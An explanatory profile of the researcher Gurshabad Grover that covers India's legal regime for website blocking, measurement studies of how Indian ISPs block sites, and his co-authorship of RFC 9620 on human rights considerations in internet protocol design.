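# Gurshabad Grover: technologist and internet governance researcher

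## Career, from a parliamentary fellowship to digital rights research

Gurshabad Grover is an Indian technologist and legal researcher who studies internet censorship, surveillance and network security. Much of his research measures how India's internet service providers block websites on official orders. He also co-wrote RFC 9620, which gives designers of internet protocols guidance on human rights. His website lists articles he wrote on surveillance and technology law for *The Hindu*, *The Indian Express* and *Hindustan Times*.

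The evidence for Grover's career is mostly short profiles. Few are dated, and more than one describes a post he has since left as current, so the order of events is based on the handful of documents that are dated or archived.

### Education, Parliament and CIS

Grover holds a degree in computer science and engineering, according to *Gurshabad Grover*, an undated author's note on the Indian legal news site The Leaflet. The note does not name the university, and neither do his website or the biographies published by event organisers.

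His first known post was a fellowship as a Legislative Assistant to a Member of Parliament (LAMP). PRS Legislative Research, an Indian organisation that provides research to legislators, devised the scheme in 2010 and launched it with the Constitution Club of India. According to PRS's *The LAMP Fellowship*, each fellow works with one MP, mostly on parliamentary business. The scheme began with 12 fellows and later grew to more than 40. They work with MPs from across the parties. Neither The Leaflet nor Grover gives the year of his fellowship or the name of his MP.

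Afterwards he joined the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research organisation in Bengaluru founded in 2008. CIS studies digital technology from policy and academic perspectives, and its subjects, listed on his author page there (*Gurshabad Grover*), range from accessibility for disabled people and open-source software to telecommunications reform, privacy and cybersecurity. Grover managed legal and technical research in the freedom of expression team. The Leaflet lists his interests at the time as constitutional law, companies' liability for what their users post, and the public interest in bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. On his personal page, Grover describes the CIS job more broadly, as leading research on internet governance and civil liberties, which may reflect a promotion or only a looser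 summary.

The exact dates of his time at CIS are unclear. His author page shows only his ten latest contributions, all from 2020, so it does not show when he joined. They include a post of 17 January on *How India Censors the Web*, the first of his two studies of website blocking, and job advertisements for a technology researcher and a policy officer. He did not leave in December 2020, since a draft of RFC 9620 from March 2022 still lists CIS beside his name.

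By February 2023 the draft listed no employer for him. *CensorWatch* (Katira, Grover and colleagues, 2023), the second blocking study, also listed no affiliation for Grover, though it gave CIS as Divyank Katira's. He probably left CIS between those two drafts, but this isn't proof, since authors can be slow to update an affiliation and some leave it off.

### Fellowships and later posts

Grover's next known position was an Information Controls Fellowship from the Open Technology Fund (OTF), a non-profit authorised by the United States Congress. According to the *OTF Annual Report FY 2022* (2024), the fund aims to advance internet freedom in repressive environments by supporting research and open-source tools. The fellowship pays for research into how governments restrict the flow of information, cut internet access and censor content, and for work on countering these practices, according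 to Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto.

His host was the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI). The Berkman Klein Center's profile of OONI's director, *Maria Xynou*, describes OONI as a non-profit that provides free software and open data that the public can use to monitor internet censorship.

On 8 May 2023 the fund published his summary of the work. In *The decentralised infrastructure of online censorship in Asia*, Grover (2023) compared India, Pakistan and Indonesia, using network measurements and a study of each country's law. All three had relied on ISPs to block content, but under different rules. Pakistan's law lets anyone harmed by a blocking order appeal against the telecommunications authority, which issues the orders, and the Islamabad High Court had told the authority to hear people before blocking their content. The authority was also moving towards central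 control, with a monitoring system at the points where traffic enters and leaves the country. In Indonesia, blocking varied between ISPs even though the country published its list of blocked sites, because regulations of 2014 also let ISPs block sites at their own discretion. Some customers lost access to Reddit and Vimeo while others kept it.

The fellowship also produced a paper on due process in online censorship, for which Grover credits Divyansha Sehgal as co-author, and an analysis of India's draft telecommunications bill of 2022, for which he credits Anunay Kulshrestha. During the fellowship, he and Katira developed a questionnaire that campaigners can use to press ISPs on human rights. He and Simone Basso of OONI also investigated the quality of OONI's data, in which many instances of censorship had been recorded as network errors.

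The fellowship's start date is uncertain. The summary includes a diagram of Pakistani networks with data from April 2022, so some of the research was probably under way within weeks of the draft that still listed him at CIS. The two positions may have overlapped. Lawfare's undated profile, *Gurshabad Grover*, describes him as a current fellow studying South Asia. Indonesia lies outside that region, so the profile may date from an early stage of the project, or it may be imprecise.

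Grover's personal page lists three further positions in the present tense. He writes that he works in the secretariat of the Progressive International, a network of left-wing parties, unions and movements from many countries, and that he is interim head of the Global Digital Programme at ARTICLE 19. He also describes himself as a fellow of the Iran Cyber Dialogue, a forum on internet freedom in Iran, for which he was studying the design of systems that resist censorship. In addition to these positions, the page lists him as co-chair of the Public Interest Technology Group and a member of the critical infrastructure lab's advisory board.

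ARTICLE 19 is an international organisation that defends freedom of expression and has nine regional hubs (ARTICLE 19, 2024). Its digital programme tries to bring human rights into the design, standardisation and deployment of internet infrastructure, according to the security forum GLOBSEC. A speaker biography for GLOBSEC's 2023 conference lists Grover's colleague Mehwish as head of the programme, so Grover's interim term probably started after that biography appeared. An archived copy of his personal page shows that it had started by April 2024.

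A second archived copy of his personal page, from September 2025, has the same text and still places him at ARTICLE 19. However, a profile for an event on 13 May 2025, *Gurshabad Grover*, lists the ARTICLE 19 post among his previous work. The profile is better evidence because it was prepared for a particular day, whereas the personal page had not changed in seventeen months and was most likely out of date. If so, the interim headship ended between April 2024 and May 2025. The profile does not mention the Progressive International or the Iran Cyber Dialogue, so it does not show whether those positions had also ended.

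By then Grover was co-lead of the Internet Research Lab, where his work covered information and communication technology, law and human rights. He was still co-chair of the Public Interest Technology Group. In a June 2025 Bluesky post, he mentioned collaborating on an international report about companies that sell technology for monitoring workers, but he did not name an employer. The May 2025 profile is the latest dated evidence of a position he held, and his position in 2026 is unclear.

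### How India orders websites blocked

Most of Grover's research concerns a system in which the state decides what to block and private companies block it. Indian law calls these companies intermediaries, a term for any business that carries or hosts other people's content, including ISPs and social media platforms.

The main power is Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, 2000, which lets the central government order blocking on fixed grounds, including the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, and preventing incitement to certain offences. A committee of government employees handles the orders, and no judge or parliamentary body reviews them at the time. Rules from 2009 set the procedure. They include a confidentiality clause that stops ISPs from sharing the orders they receive (Sinha, 2026, *India's Decentralized System of Internet Censorship*).

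According to Grover, the regulations contain one safeguard, which requires the government to contact affected creators and website owners before it blocks content. He and his colleagues interviewed people whose content the government had blocked, from news publications to activists. Most had heard nothing from the government before or after the order, although many were well known and easy to reach. The interviews cannot establish how often this happens across all blocking orders, but they cast doubt on the explanation that officials could not find the people concerned.

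Section 79 of the same Act, by contrast, conditionally protects an intermediary from liability for its users' content. Under Section 79(3)(b), a company loses this protection if it fails to promptly remove unlawful content after the government notifies it. Read narrowly, the clause only sets out when a company can be sued or prosecuted over such content. The government reads it as a separate power to issue takedown notices without using Section 69A or following the 2009 procedure.

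Courts also order blocks, and ISPs have a contractual duty to block sites in addition to their statutory duties. Saini (2026), in *India's crude Internet censorship regime*, quotes the licence every ISP needs, which requires it to block sites "as identified and directed by the Licensor from time to time". The government sometimes announces what it has blocked, as it did in 2020 with 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok. More often, Saini observes, a block comes to light when users find that a site has stopped working and ask why.

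None of these instruments sets out how ISPs should block sites. OONI's *Investigating TLS blocking in India* (2020) noted that the government gives no technical specifications, so each provider picks its own method. Some methods are much harder for customers to get around than others, and some produce what looks like an ordinary connection failure instead of a notice that the site is blocked.

Official replies show that little of this had changed by 2026. In June 2025 Ramu Sriram used the Right to Information Act to ask the Department of Telecommunications for a full list of blocked websites, the methods of blocking and copies of the orders. The department answered that court-ordered blocks were on its website, that Section 69A orders were confidential, and that ISPs carried out blocking "by appropriate technical method". The Central Information Commission dismissed his complaint on 14 September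 in *Ramu Sriram vs Department Of Telecommunications* (2026). In this type of complaint, the commission considers only whether officials withheld information in bad faith or without reasonable cause, and it found no sign that they had. It did not decide whether the orders should be secret.

The government's power to block content under Section 69A has grown. In June 2026 the Delhi High Court upheld a temporary block on the messaging service Telegram. Jha's *Social media platforms can be blocked in entirety under Section 69A* reports that the court reasoned that the "information" the government can block under the section can include a whole platform.

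Blocking orders have also become more frequent. Gupta (2026), in *Three Justifications—and the AI Accelerant—of India's Digital Censorship Infrastructure*, cites press figures that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued about 6,000 orders a year between January 2018 and October 2023, roughly 12,600 in 2024 and 24,300 in 2025. The number of blocked accounts and posts is higher still, because a single order can cover dozens of them, and sometimes hundreds.

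### Sahyog and the courts

The largest recent change is Sahyog, a government portal through which officials send takedown notices to online platforms. Gupta traces it to a pandemic-era tool for coordination between agencies, under the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre. In October 2023 the electronics ministry issued a memorandum that treated Section 79 as an independent source of takedown authority, and the portal began operating a year later. An officer fills in a form, and the system generates a legal notice that goes to the company. State police forces used the portal to send 2,312 orders to 19 platforms in the first year.

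The government justifies the portal by citing fraud, child sexual abuse material and the safety of women online. Gupta objects that the orders also reached parody accounts, journalists and opposition politicians. He is a lawyer in several challenges to the rules on intermediaries, so his account comes from one side of the dispute. Companies have also had less time to question a notice since 20 February 2026, because they must comply with certain takedown directions within three hours instead of 36.

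X Corp, which owns the social network X, brought the leading case against Sahyog. It argues that Section 79(3)(b) gives officers no independent power to issue blocking orders, and that the government must use Section 69A and follow its safeguards. A single judge of the Karnataka High Court rejected the challenge in September 2025, and X appealed. DigiPub, an association of digital news publishers, filed its own appeal, while the comedian Kunal Kamra and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani brought cases in the Bombay High Court. The Supreme Court halted all four cases on 22 July 2026, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The government had asked the Supreme Court to transfer the cases to itself and rule on whether Section 79(3)(b) is constitutional, according to Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog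 portal* (2026).

The stay paused the challenges but left the portal running. In August, X asked a third court, the Gujarat High Court, to modify a direction to join Sahyog, as LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reported. The Bombay court adjourned its two cases indefinitely in September, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*. The Supreme Court has shown some enthusiasm for the portal as a way to find and remove child abuse material. The judges wrote that they expected much more of it than it could yet do, in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). The transfer petitions and the question of whether the notices are lawful appear to be still pending.

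One court has moved against secrecy in blocking orders, a direction that Grover's interviews would support. In October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court held that when the government sends a platform an order against a social media page, the user must receive it too, according to Hindustan Times' *HC: Social media user must get govt order of content blocking* (2026). The rules contain no such requirement, but the court considered notice essential to natural justice, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). The ruling concerns social media pages and channels, and it is less certain whether it would help the owner of a website that ISPs have blocked.

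## Measuring how Indian internet providers block websites

The Indian government keeps most of its blocking orders secret, so researchers have to test connections themselves to learn which sites ISPs block. Grover co-wrote two studies based on such tests, one from 2020 and one from 2023. Both cover which blocking methods ISPs use and whether all ISPs block the same sites. He shared first authorship of the 2020 study with Kushagra Singh, and Varun Bansal was the third author. Singh and Bansal both gave CIS as their affiliation but used email addresses at IIIT-Delhi, a technical university. All three also worked on the 2023 study, whose first author was Divyank Katira of CIS.

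### Where an ISP can interfere

A browser takes several steps to open a website, and an ISP can interfere at each one. The browser first looks up the site's numerical IP address in the Domain Name System (DNS). Most customers use their ISP's DNS server, so the ISP can return a false address or reply that the site does not exist. It can also intercept queries to another company's DNS server and send back false answers.

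The browser then contacts the address it received. If it uses plain HTTP, the request is unencrypted and includes the site's name. An ISP that reads the name can break the connection or send back its own page. HTTPS encrypts the request, but browsers have traditionally sent the site's name unencrypted in the Server Name Indication (SNI) field while setting up the connection. Because one server can host many sites, this field identifies the one being requested. An ISP can cut the connection based on this name, but it cannot show the customer a notice explaining why.

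Singh, Grover and Bansal (2020), in *How India Censors the Web*, designed a test for each blocking method. False DNS answers are difficult to detect because large sites have many addresses and often give different ones to users in different places. The researchers therefore looked up every site through five control networks that they considered free of censorship. Three were connections through the Tor anonymity network with exits in the United States, Canada and Australia, and two were encrypted DNS services run by Cloudflare and Google. If the ISP's answer matched any of the control answers, they treated it as genuine. They counted an error, or an address that cannot exist on the public internet, as blocking.

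That left the sites for which the ISP gave a plausible address that no control network had returned. ISPs that falsify answers usually send every blocked site to the same address, so the researchers calculated the share of these sites that pointed to the most common address, *f*. They did the same for each control network and took the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of those shares. If *f* − *μ* > 3*σ*, they concluded that the ISP was tampering with DNS and counted every site it sent to that address as blocked. The rule depends on a list made up largely of sites that ISPs probably block. With a random sample of websites, the rise in *f* could be too small to notice.

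To detect HTTP blocking, they requested each site through the ISP and through five control servers abroad. They counted a reset connection or a different status code as blocking. When both sides returned a page, they compared its length and its HTML tags, again with a threshold of three standard deviations. They also compared the destinations of redirects and the headers of error messages.

For the SNI test, the researchers connected to an unrelated server that accepts any name in the SNI field, and entered the name of a potentially blocked site. Only the name linked the connection to that site, so a failure suggested that the ISP was reacting to the name. They also looked for ISPs that blocked whole IP addresses and found none, which did not surprise them, since many unrelated sites can share an address.

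### Six ISPs and 4,379 websites

The researchers started with 9,673 web addresses. Most came from court orders, and the rest from published or leaked government orders and from user reports collected by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. The researchers reduced these to 5,798 domains, of which 4,379 were still active. They tested the sites on six ISPs that together had 98.82% of India's internet subscribers.

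The researchers classified 3,000 responses by hand to check the HTTP test. The test caught 99% of the censored responses (a recall of 0.99), but 29% of the responses it flagged were false alarms (a precision of 0.71). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83, compared with 0.80 for OONI's method, 0.70 for comparing page lengths and 0.52 for comparing HTML structure. False alarms could make the ISPs' lists look more different than they were. The researchers also matched responses to the notices of particular ISPs, which may have removed some false alarms, but they did not report how many remained.

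| ISP | Methods found | Sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | DNS, HTTP | 3,721 |
| Jio | HTTP, SNI | 3,340 |
| MTNL | DNS | 3,182 |
| BSNL | DNS | 3,033 |
| Vodafone | HTTP | 2,273 |
| Airtel | DNS, HTTP | 1,892 |

Of the 4,379 sites, 4,033 were blocked by at least one ISP, but only 1,115 by all six. The six ISPs had no blocking method in common. Jio, which served about half of India's internet users, used SNI inspection for 2,951 of its 3,340 blocked sites, a technique that nobody had previously documented in India. ACT blocked 233 sites through DNS alone, 1,873 through HTTP alone and 1,615 through both, so a customer who switched to an encrypted DNS service would have regained access to only the 233.

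Two providers' block lists could differ widely. ACT blocked 3,721 of the 4,033 sites, nearly twice as many as Airtel, which blocked 1,892. Both must therefore have blocked at least 1,580 of the same sites. The overlap between their lists, measured as the number of sites on both divided by the number on either, was at least 1,580 ÷ 4,033, or about 0.39. If ACT blocked every site that Airtel did, the overlap was at most 1,892 ÷ 3,721, or about 0.51.

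All six ISPs blocked few of the same sites, partly because Airtel blocked only 1,892. Of those, 777 were each open on at least one other ISP. There were also 215 sites that only one ISP blocked, including 62 that only ACT blocked.

In a follow-up in May and June 2020, OONI tested four sites on ACT, Airtel and Jio and found that Airtel was also blocking by SNI. Jio blocked a connection naming Pornhub when it went to Pornhub's real address, but not when it went to an unrelated server. Singh and colleagues had always connected to an unrelated server, so their test would have missed blocks of this kind and may have undercounted Jio's.

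### CensorWatch

Testing a few large ISPs from one location each could not show what smaller companies did or whether blocking varied by region, so Katira and colleagues built CensorWatch, an Android app that let volunteers run the tests on their own connections. The test list grew to 10,372 sites, mainly because a whistleblower had leaked blocking orders to the Internet Freedom Foundation. The app collected 8.9 million measurements in 25 states and territories from 71 autonomous systems, the networks that make up the internet. One ISP can run several autonomous systems.

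The number of volunteers is unclear. The paper's introduction refers to 331 users, but its methods section refers to 331 test runs. Grover's fellowship essay also gives the figure as 331 users. If 331 is the number of runs, there may have been fewer volunteers, because one person could run the tests more than once.

The tests carried some risk for volunteers because someone watching the network could mistake them for attempts to visit thousands of blocked sites. The researchers found no case of an Indian resident facing action for trying to reach blocked material, and the blocking rules do not prohibit it, but other provisions punish anyone who causes obscene material to be transmitted. The app therefore requested only robots.txt, a small file of instructions for search engines, from the sites. Its SNI test did not contact the listed sites. Before the first run, the app explained the project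 and its risks and asked for consent. The server deleted volunteers' IP addresses daily after recording which network they belonged to.

About 5.2% of the measurements ended in technical errors. Nearly three-quarters of these were HTTP requests that received no answer within two seconds. Repeating failed tests would have reduced the errors but made the app much slower, and the researchers preferred to have more volunteers. They discarded many errors and relied on repeated runs from the same networks to fill the gaps. The app could also have missed real blocks because it could not tell an ordinary DNS error from a false reply that a site did not exist, the method Airtel had used to block sites in the 2020 study.

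HTTP blocking was the most common method, appearing on 64 of the 71 networks. It is easy to get around because more than 90% of web connections now use encryption. SNI blocking appeared on 16 networks, with Jio and Airtel accounting for most of it. Ten of the 16 had only a handful of cases, probably because their traffic passed through another company's filters. DNS blocking was most extensive on ACT and the state-owned BSNL, and ACT also intercepted queries to public DNS servers.

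To compare networks, the researchers used a shorter list of 7,336 sites, 6,787 of which were blocked by at least one network. They write that most networks blocked between 5,000 and 7,000 sites, but only 20 of the 57 networks in their appendix reached 5,000. Many of the low figures are unreliable, however, often because they come from about one run and in some cases because thousands of results were inconclusive. The researchers also counted a site as blocked if a single measurement confirmed it, so networks with more runs had more chances to add blocked sites.

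The largest networks give a better comparison. Airtel's main fixed-line network blocked 5,715 sites over about 52 runs, while BSNL's blocked 6,433 over only 17. Airtel's network was tested more often and still showed fewer blocks, so the difference is probably real, but it is much smaller than the differences in 2020. ACT's most-tested network blocked 6,270 sites, and its overlap with Airtel, calculated as before, is between 0.77 and 0.91. Airtel may have since blocked more of the sites it was ordered to block, or the 2020 tests may have missed some of its blocks.

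The number of blocked sites varied little between states, with most having between 6,200 and 6,600. This is limited evidence of uniform blocking, because each state's figure combines every network tested there. Two neighbours on different networks could have very different access even if their state's total was close to the national one. Locations were also uncertain. Volunteers reported their own state, and in 98 of the 331 runs it did not match the location inferred from their IP address.

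### Whether the differences show arbitrary blocking

Both papers conclude that ISPs either fail to follow blocking orders properly or block sites without a legal basis. India's net neutrality rules prohibit ISPs from restricting sites on their own initiative. An ISP that ignores an order blocks fewer sites but does not break this rule. Differences between ISPs' blocklists are not enough to tell which failure occurred, and some of the differences have innocent explanations.

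Secrecy is the most difficult explanation to rule out, since an ISP that appears to act alone may be following an order that researchers have never seen. ISPs may also receive the same order and act on it at different times. On 25 March 2025, the Department of Telecommunications instructed ISPs, in *Compliance of the Hon'ble Court orders*, to check its website regularly for court orders to block or unblock sites. Relying on ISPs to check a web page will probably cause delays.

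Blocking can also depend on the route that traffic takes. For *Pathfinder* (2024), researchers in Bangalore requested the same test domain from servers on three cloud services. They received a block page when connecting to Microsoft's servers but not to Amazon's or Google's, and traced the filter to Airtel's network. A customer could therefore encounter a block that their own ISP had not imposed. Singh and colleagues removed such cases when they recognised another ISP's notice, but this method cannot identify cases where the connection fails without a notice.

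Katira and colleagues addressed part of the problem by checking sites against particular orders. In November 2018 the Madras High Court told ISPs to block 3,745 sites for 16 days to prevent piracy of the Tamil film *2.0*. The producers withdrew the case in early 2019, yet CensorWatch found 2,370 of the sites still blocked on at least one ISP. The researchers acknowledge that many of these sites may have been subject to other orders, because sites that host pirated films attract repeated injunctions. ISPs probably fail to remove expired blocks, but this count does not establish how many of the 2,370 blocks were unlawful.

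The case of Avaaz, a campaigning organisation, is stronger. On 18 January 2019 the telecommunications department told all ISPs to unblock its website. CensorWatch tested the site on 63 networks and found that only Hathway, YOU Broadband and RailTel still blocked it. The app came after the 2020 study, so those ISPs had had at least a year to comply. A later secret order is possible but unlikely, because the other 60 networks left the site open. However, this is only one order, and most networks had obeyed it.

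The researchers' examples of arbitrary blocking are less convincing. YouTube was blocked on one network and GitHub, a site for sharing software code, on another, but a filter on a volunteer's home or office connection could have caused this. Riedler, Ververis and Bajpai, in *The WorldWideBlock Toolkit* (2026), warn that volunteers' measurements often cannot distinguish local filters from blocking by the ISP. The web version of Telegram was unavailable on 31 networks. It is unlikely that so many companies independently chose to block it, which suggests an undisclosed order or one that some ISPs had failed to lift.

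The studies show that customers of different ISPs had access to different sites, and that some ISPs kept blocks in place after the legal reason for them had ended. They do not show how often ISPs block sites on their own initiative, because determining that would require the blocking orders.

### Failed measurements and the comparison with Pakistan and Indonesia

During his fellowship, Grover examined a weakness in OONI's data, which many researchers use to study censorship. Volunteers run OONI's software to test a site from their own connections, and a control server tests it from elsewhere. OONI records the result as confirmed blocking, possible blocking, an accessible site or a failed measurement. Its public website hid failed measurements by default, and its documentation advised researchers to discard them.

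In *How we're improving OONI data quality*, Grover and Basso (2023) manually checked the 100 most recent failures from each of India, Pakistan and Indonesia. They judged that 31 of the Indian failures, 90 of the Pakistani and 86 of the Indonesian were probably censorship. In Pakistan, half of the failures came from block pages so badly formed that OONI's software did not recognise them. In Indonesia, most came from a bug in the Android version that gave every DNS failure the same error code. The Indian failures had more varied causes. In the 31 probable cases of censorship, a filter had apparently cut the connection. Another 27 were redirect loops, probably because OONI's software mishandled cookies, and about 30 involved websites that were down or misconfigured.

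Discarding the same number of failures from each country would therefore have lost more evidence from Pakistan or Indonesia than from India. The study does not show how much blocking OONI missed overall, because it did not measure what share of all censorship was among the failures. Most of the sample also came from three days in June 2022. The study was useful in practice because it identified particular bugs, several of which OONI fixed.

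Grover's comparison of the three countries for the Open Technology Fund used OONI's data and the CensorWatch results. In Pakistan, most of the ISPs he examined reached the wider internet through two networks, PTCL and Transworld, which makes central control easier. Pakistan's regulator reportedly wanted all ISPs to send their customers' DNS queries to specified servers, and a similar proposal appeared in Indonesia in 2022. He found no evidence that either country had done this. He had also summarised the findings in an essay for a book. The IETF's abstract of a later workshop talk, *The infrastructure of censorship in Asia*, identifies the book as *Eaten by the Internet*.

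Grover argues that decentralised censorship is not necessarily better for internet freedom than a national firewall. ISPs can add their own blocks or hide why a site does not load. They can also limit the harm by reading orders narrowly and choosing methods that let customers see that a site is blocked. Telling customers about a block is becoming harder because notices work best over unencrypted HTTP, which few sites still use. Katira and colleagues found that even DNS blocking shows a notice only when the browser loads the site over unencrypted HTTP.

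### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Poisoned Wells*, by the security researcher Karan Saini, is the largest test of whether these findings still hold. In 2025 he checked 294 million domains on the DNS servers of six ISPs, including four from the 2020 study (Jio, Airtel, ACT and MTNL). Writing for the Internet Governance Project, he reported 43,083 blocked domains, only 1,414 of which were blocked by all six ISPs.

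The number of domains each ISP blocked ranged from 9,414 on Connect Broadband to 27,649 on Airtel, according to Newsreel Asia's *From the Editor's Desk* (2026). Airtel had the shortest list in 2020 and now had the longest. Jio, where Singh and colleagues had found no DNS blocking, used it for 15,245 domains. The overall total cannot be used to show that blocking grew from the 4,033 sites found in 2020 and the 6,787 found in 2023, because the earlier researchers tested only a few thousand sites that they already suspected were blocked. Newsreel Asia nonetheless describes the total as a dramatic increase on those figures.

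The share of domains that all six ISPs blocked, about 3%, also can't be compared with the 28% in 2020. Saini tested only DNS, so a site that one ISP blocked by DNS and another by SNI would count as a disagreement in his data. For the same reason, his results can't support Sinha's claim that DNS tampering has become the preferred method in India. Riedler and colleagues still found clear evidence of HTTP or SNI blocking in India, using data from September 2024 to February 2025.

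All six ISPs blocked the same 38.6% of the domains linked to militant groups, but only 4.5% of the piracy sites and 0.5% of the pornography sites. Saini suggests that ISPs may take security orders more seriously. Piracy sites also change their addresses often, and ISPs may differ in how many of the new addresses they block.

Some of the differences look like mistakes. Airtel blocked every domain ending in .yokohama, including ones that do not exist, according to ThePrint's *India has currently blocked at least 43,000 domains* (2026). MTNL blocked the workplace messaging service Slack and Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Saini suspects that MTNL applied a list meant for government offices to its ordinary customers. In a case like Avaaz's, ACT was still blocking the website of the makers of VLC, a video player, despite a 2022 government order to unblock it.

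The temporary block on Telegram in June 2026 came close to a natural experiment because the ban was public and its start date was known. In *India blocked Telegram during exams*, Xynou and Filastò (2026) found that signs of blocking rose sharply on 16 June, the day the ban began. Jio, ACT and Asianet returned false DNS answers, while Tata and Vodafone Idea appeared to interrupt encrypted connections. On other networks, connections to Telegram's IP addresses failed, a form of blocking that the 2020 study had looked for and not found. Rcom appears to have diverted Telegram's traffic by announcing false internet routes, which spread beyond India and caused outages in several other countries.

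## Human rights in internet standards

Jio and Airtel could block websites by SNI because TLS, the protocol that sets up encrypted connections, left that field readable. Engineers chose to leave it readable long before researchers found Indian ISPs using the field for censorship. From at least 2019 until 2024, Grover worked on guidelines to help engineers notice such consequences while designing a protocol.

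### How the IETF and the IRTF work

A protocol is a set of rules that lets computers exchange messages. The IETF writes many of the internet's protocols, including TLS. The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) does longer-term research alongside this work, according to Digital Watch's *Internet Engineering Task Force Open Forum* (2023). Both publish in the numbered RFC series, but the IRTF's documents are not standards.

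Anyone can take part in the IETF as an individual. Participants comment on mailing lists, attend meetings and write Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless their authors update them. In July 2019 Grover attended an IETF meeting in Montreal and joined sessions on TLS, DNS privacy and software updates for connected devices, according to CIS. He later contributed to *A Guide to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF)* by Knodel, Salazar and Ansari (2023), a handbook for public interest advocates.

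Protocol design affects privacy because computers must reveal some information to communicate, and designers influence how much and to whom. In *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations*, Grover and ten Oever (2024) give an example from IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Engineers discussed including a device's hardware identifier in its address, which would have let eavesdroppers recognise the same device at different addresses. Others have since worked on temporary addresses to prevent this. Revealing information can also harm freedom of expression, since people who fear surveillance may censor themselves, and censors can use any visible information to decide which traffic to block.

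### From RFC 8280 to RFC 9620

In *Human Rights at the IETF*, Varon and ten Oever (2015) described a lively debate at an IETF security session over a proposal to research how protocols affect human rights. The IRTF chartered the Human Rights Protocol Considerations Research Group on 30 November 2015. The group studies whether protocols can enable, strengthen or threaten human rights, particularly freedom of expression and assembly. Anyone who keeps up with its documents and mailing list can join, according to the IRTF's *Human Rights Protocol Considerations Research Group*.

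The research group's first major document was RFC 8280, *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations*, published in October 2017. Niels ten Oever, then at ARTICLE 19, wrote it with Corinne Cath of the Oxford Internet Institute. Ten Oever and Cath (2017) analysed the language of earlier RFCs, interviewed IETF members and observed working groups. They used this research to connect technical properties, such as reliability and decentralisation, with particular rights, and then wrote questions for designers under 19 headings. The document was 81 pages long, and the research group wanted a shorter version that reviewers had tested on real drafts.

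Ten Oever, who moved to the University of Amsterdam, posted the first two drafts of that version alone in 2018. Grover joined him on the third, dated 11 March 2019, which lists both men as editors (ten Oever and Grover, 2019). Grover uploaded 10 of the 22 versions, according to the drafting history in the IRTF's *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (2024). The uploads show that he stayed involved for years, but they don't identify the passages he wrote.

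The research group reached consensus in 2021, but publication took three more years. The IRTF's chair, Colin Perkins, and reviewers from its steering group asked for changes. When the steering group voted in December 2022, Melinda Shore supported publication after what she called "a long and occasionally painful journey", and thought the contentious parts now had suitable caveats. Stephen Farrell considered the draft imperfect but worth publishing as part of a continuing experiment. Eric Rescorla, who wrote the specification of TLS 1.3, sent detailed comments, and in April 2023 Perkins returned the draft to the research group until it had discussed them. The authors had dealt with the comments by October.

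One long discussion was about attribution, or whether a protocol should help identify the person behind a message. John Curran raised the question. Grover and ten Oever (2020) noted in their slides that attribution might conflict with anonymity and that the group possibly had no consensus. Two years later, they listed the attribution section among the parts that might not change. The published guidelines acknowledge that identifying information could help a victim find a wrongdoer, but conclude that collecting it would harm every user's privacy and that attribution to individuals is "most likely not consistent with human rights".

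The document appeared as RFC 9620 in September 2024. It updates RFC 8280 without replacing it. It is informational and represents the consensus of the research group. It is not an IETF product or an internet standard, and no engineer or company has to follow it.

### How a human rights review works

Any participant can review a draft at any stage, although early reviews have a better chance of changing the design. A reviewer can suggest a draft for review on the research group's mailing list or simply start work. The IRTF's *Human Rights Reviews* advises reviewers to answer the questions in the guidelines and share the result with the draft's authors and working group. Reviews are individual contributions, so the authors can ignore them.

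RFC 9620 describes five methods, which reviewers often combine:

- working through the guidelines' questions
- reading the draft closely for possible effects on networks or society
- interviewing the draft's authors and other experts
- interviewing people whom the protocol affects
- testing software that already uses the protocol

Interviews with experts can also start a conversation that makes engineers more likely to act on the review. Interviews with affected people are harder to interpret because harms are difficult to trace to one protocol, especially before many people use it. Testing software can reveal effects that nobody expected from reading the specification.

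The questions do not prescribe a design. For intermediaries, designers should ask whether the protocol depends on or allows special functions at machines between the two ends of a connection. The guidelines distinguish intermediaries from services. A website's server is a service because the user's browser contacts it openly, while a proxy that intercepts the connection is an intermediary, and the user may not know it exists. Intermediaries can block newer protocols they do not recognise.

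Under the guideline on content signals, designers should, where possible, remove unencrypted information that lets a network favour some traffic over other traffic. If they add a signal for intermediaries, it should clearly benefit users, and they should document its effects on human rights.

For confidentiality, designers need to work out what the protocol reveals to the recipient, intermediaries and anyone else involved, and whether users can limit this. The guideline on censorship resistance covers choke points and visible identifiers that make blocking easy. It also covers whether users can tell when a site is blocked and why. HTTP, for example, uses status code 451 for content that is unavailable for legal reasons.

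### Applying the questions to SNI

RFC 9620 itself uses the SNI field as an example under the guidelines on intermediaries and censorship resistance. Putting the four sets of questions to the field gives these answers:

| Guideline | Visible SNI | Encrypted SNI |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries | An ISP can read the site's name and act on it | An ISP cannot read the name without control of one end of the connection |
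| Content signals | An ISP can treat sites differently by name | An ISP can still treat traffic differently by IP address |
| Confidentiality | Anyone on the route can learn which site the user wants | Unencrypted DNS queries can still reveal the site |
| Censorship resistance | An ISP can block one site on a shared server, without giving a reason | An ISP needs another blocking method, which may also give no reason |

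Work on the guidelines made the second row easier to answer. In the March 2019 draft, the section then titled "content agnosticism" covered whether a protocol itself made decisions based on the content of traffic. TLS does not, so a reviewer could have answered no and missed the problem. The published version covers information that others could use to discriminate, which clearly includes a visible site name.

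Encrypted Client Hello, the proposed remedy, was still a draft in August 2024. The browser obtains a public key for the site, usually through DNS, and uses it to encrypt the site's name. An observer sees only a substitute name, such as the hosting company's. Both the browser and the server must support the system.

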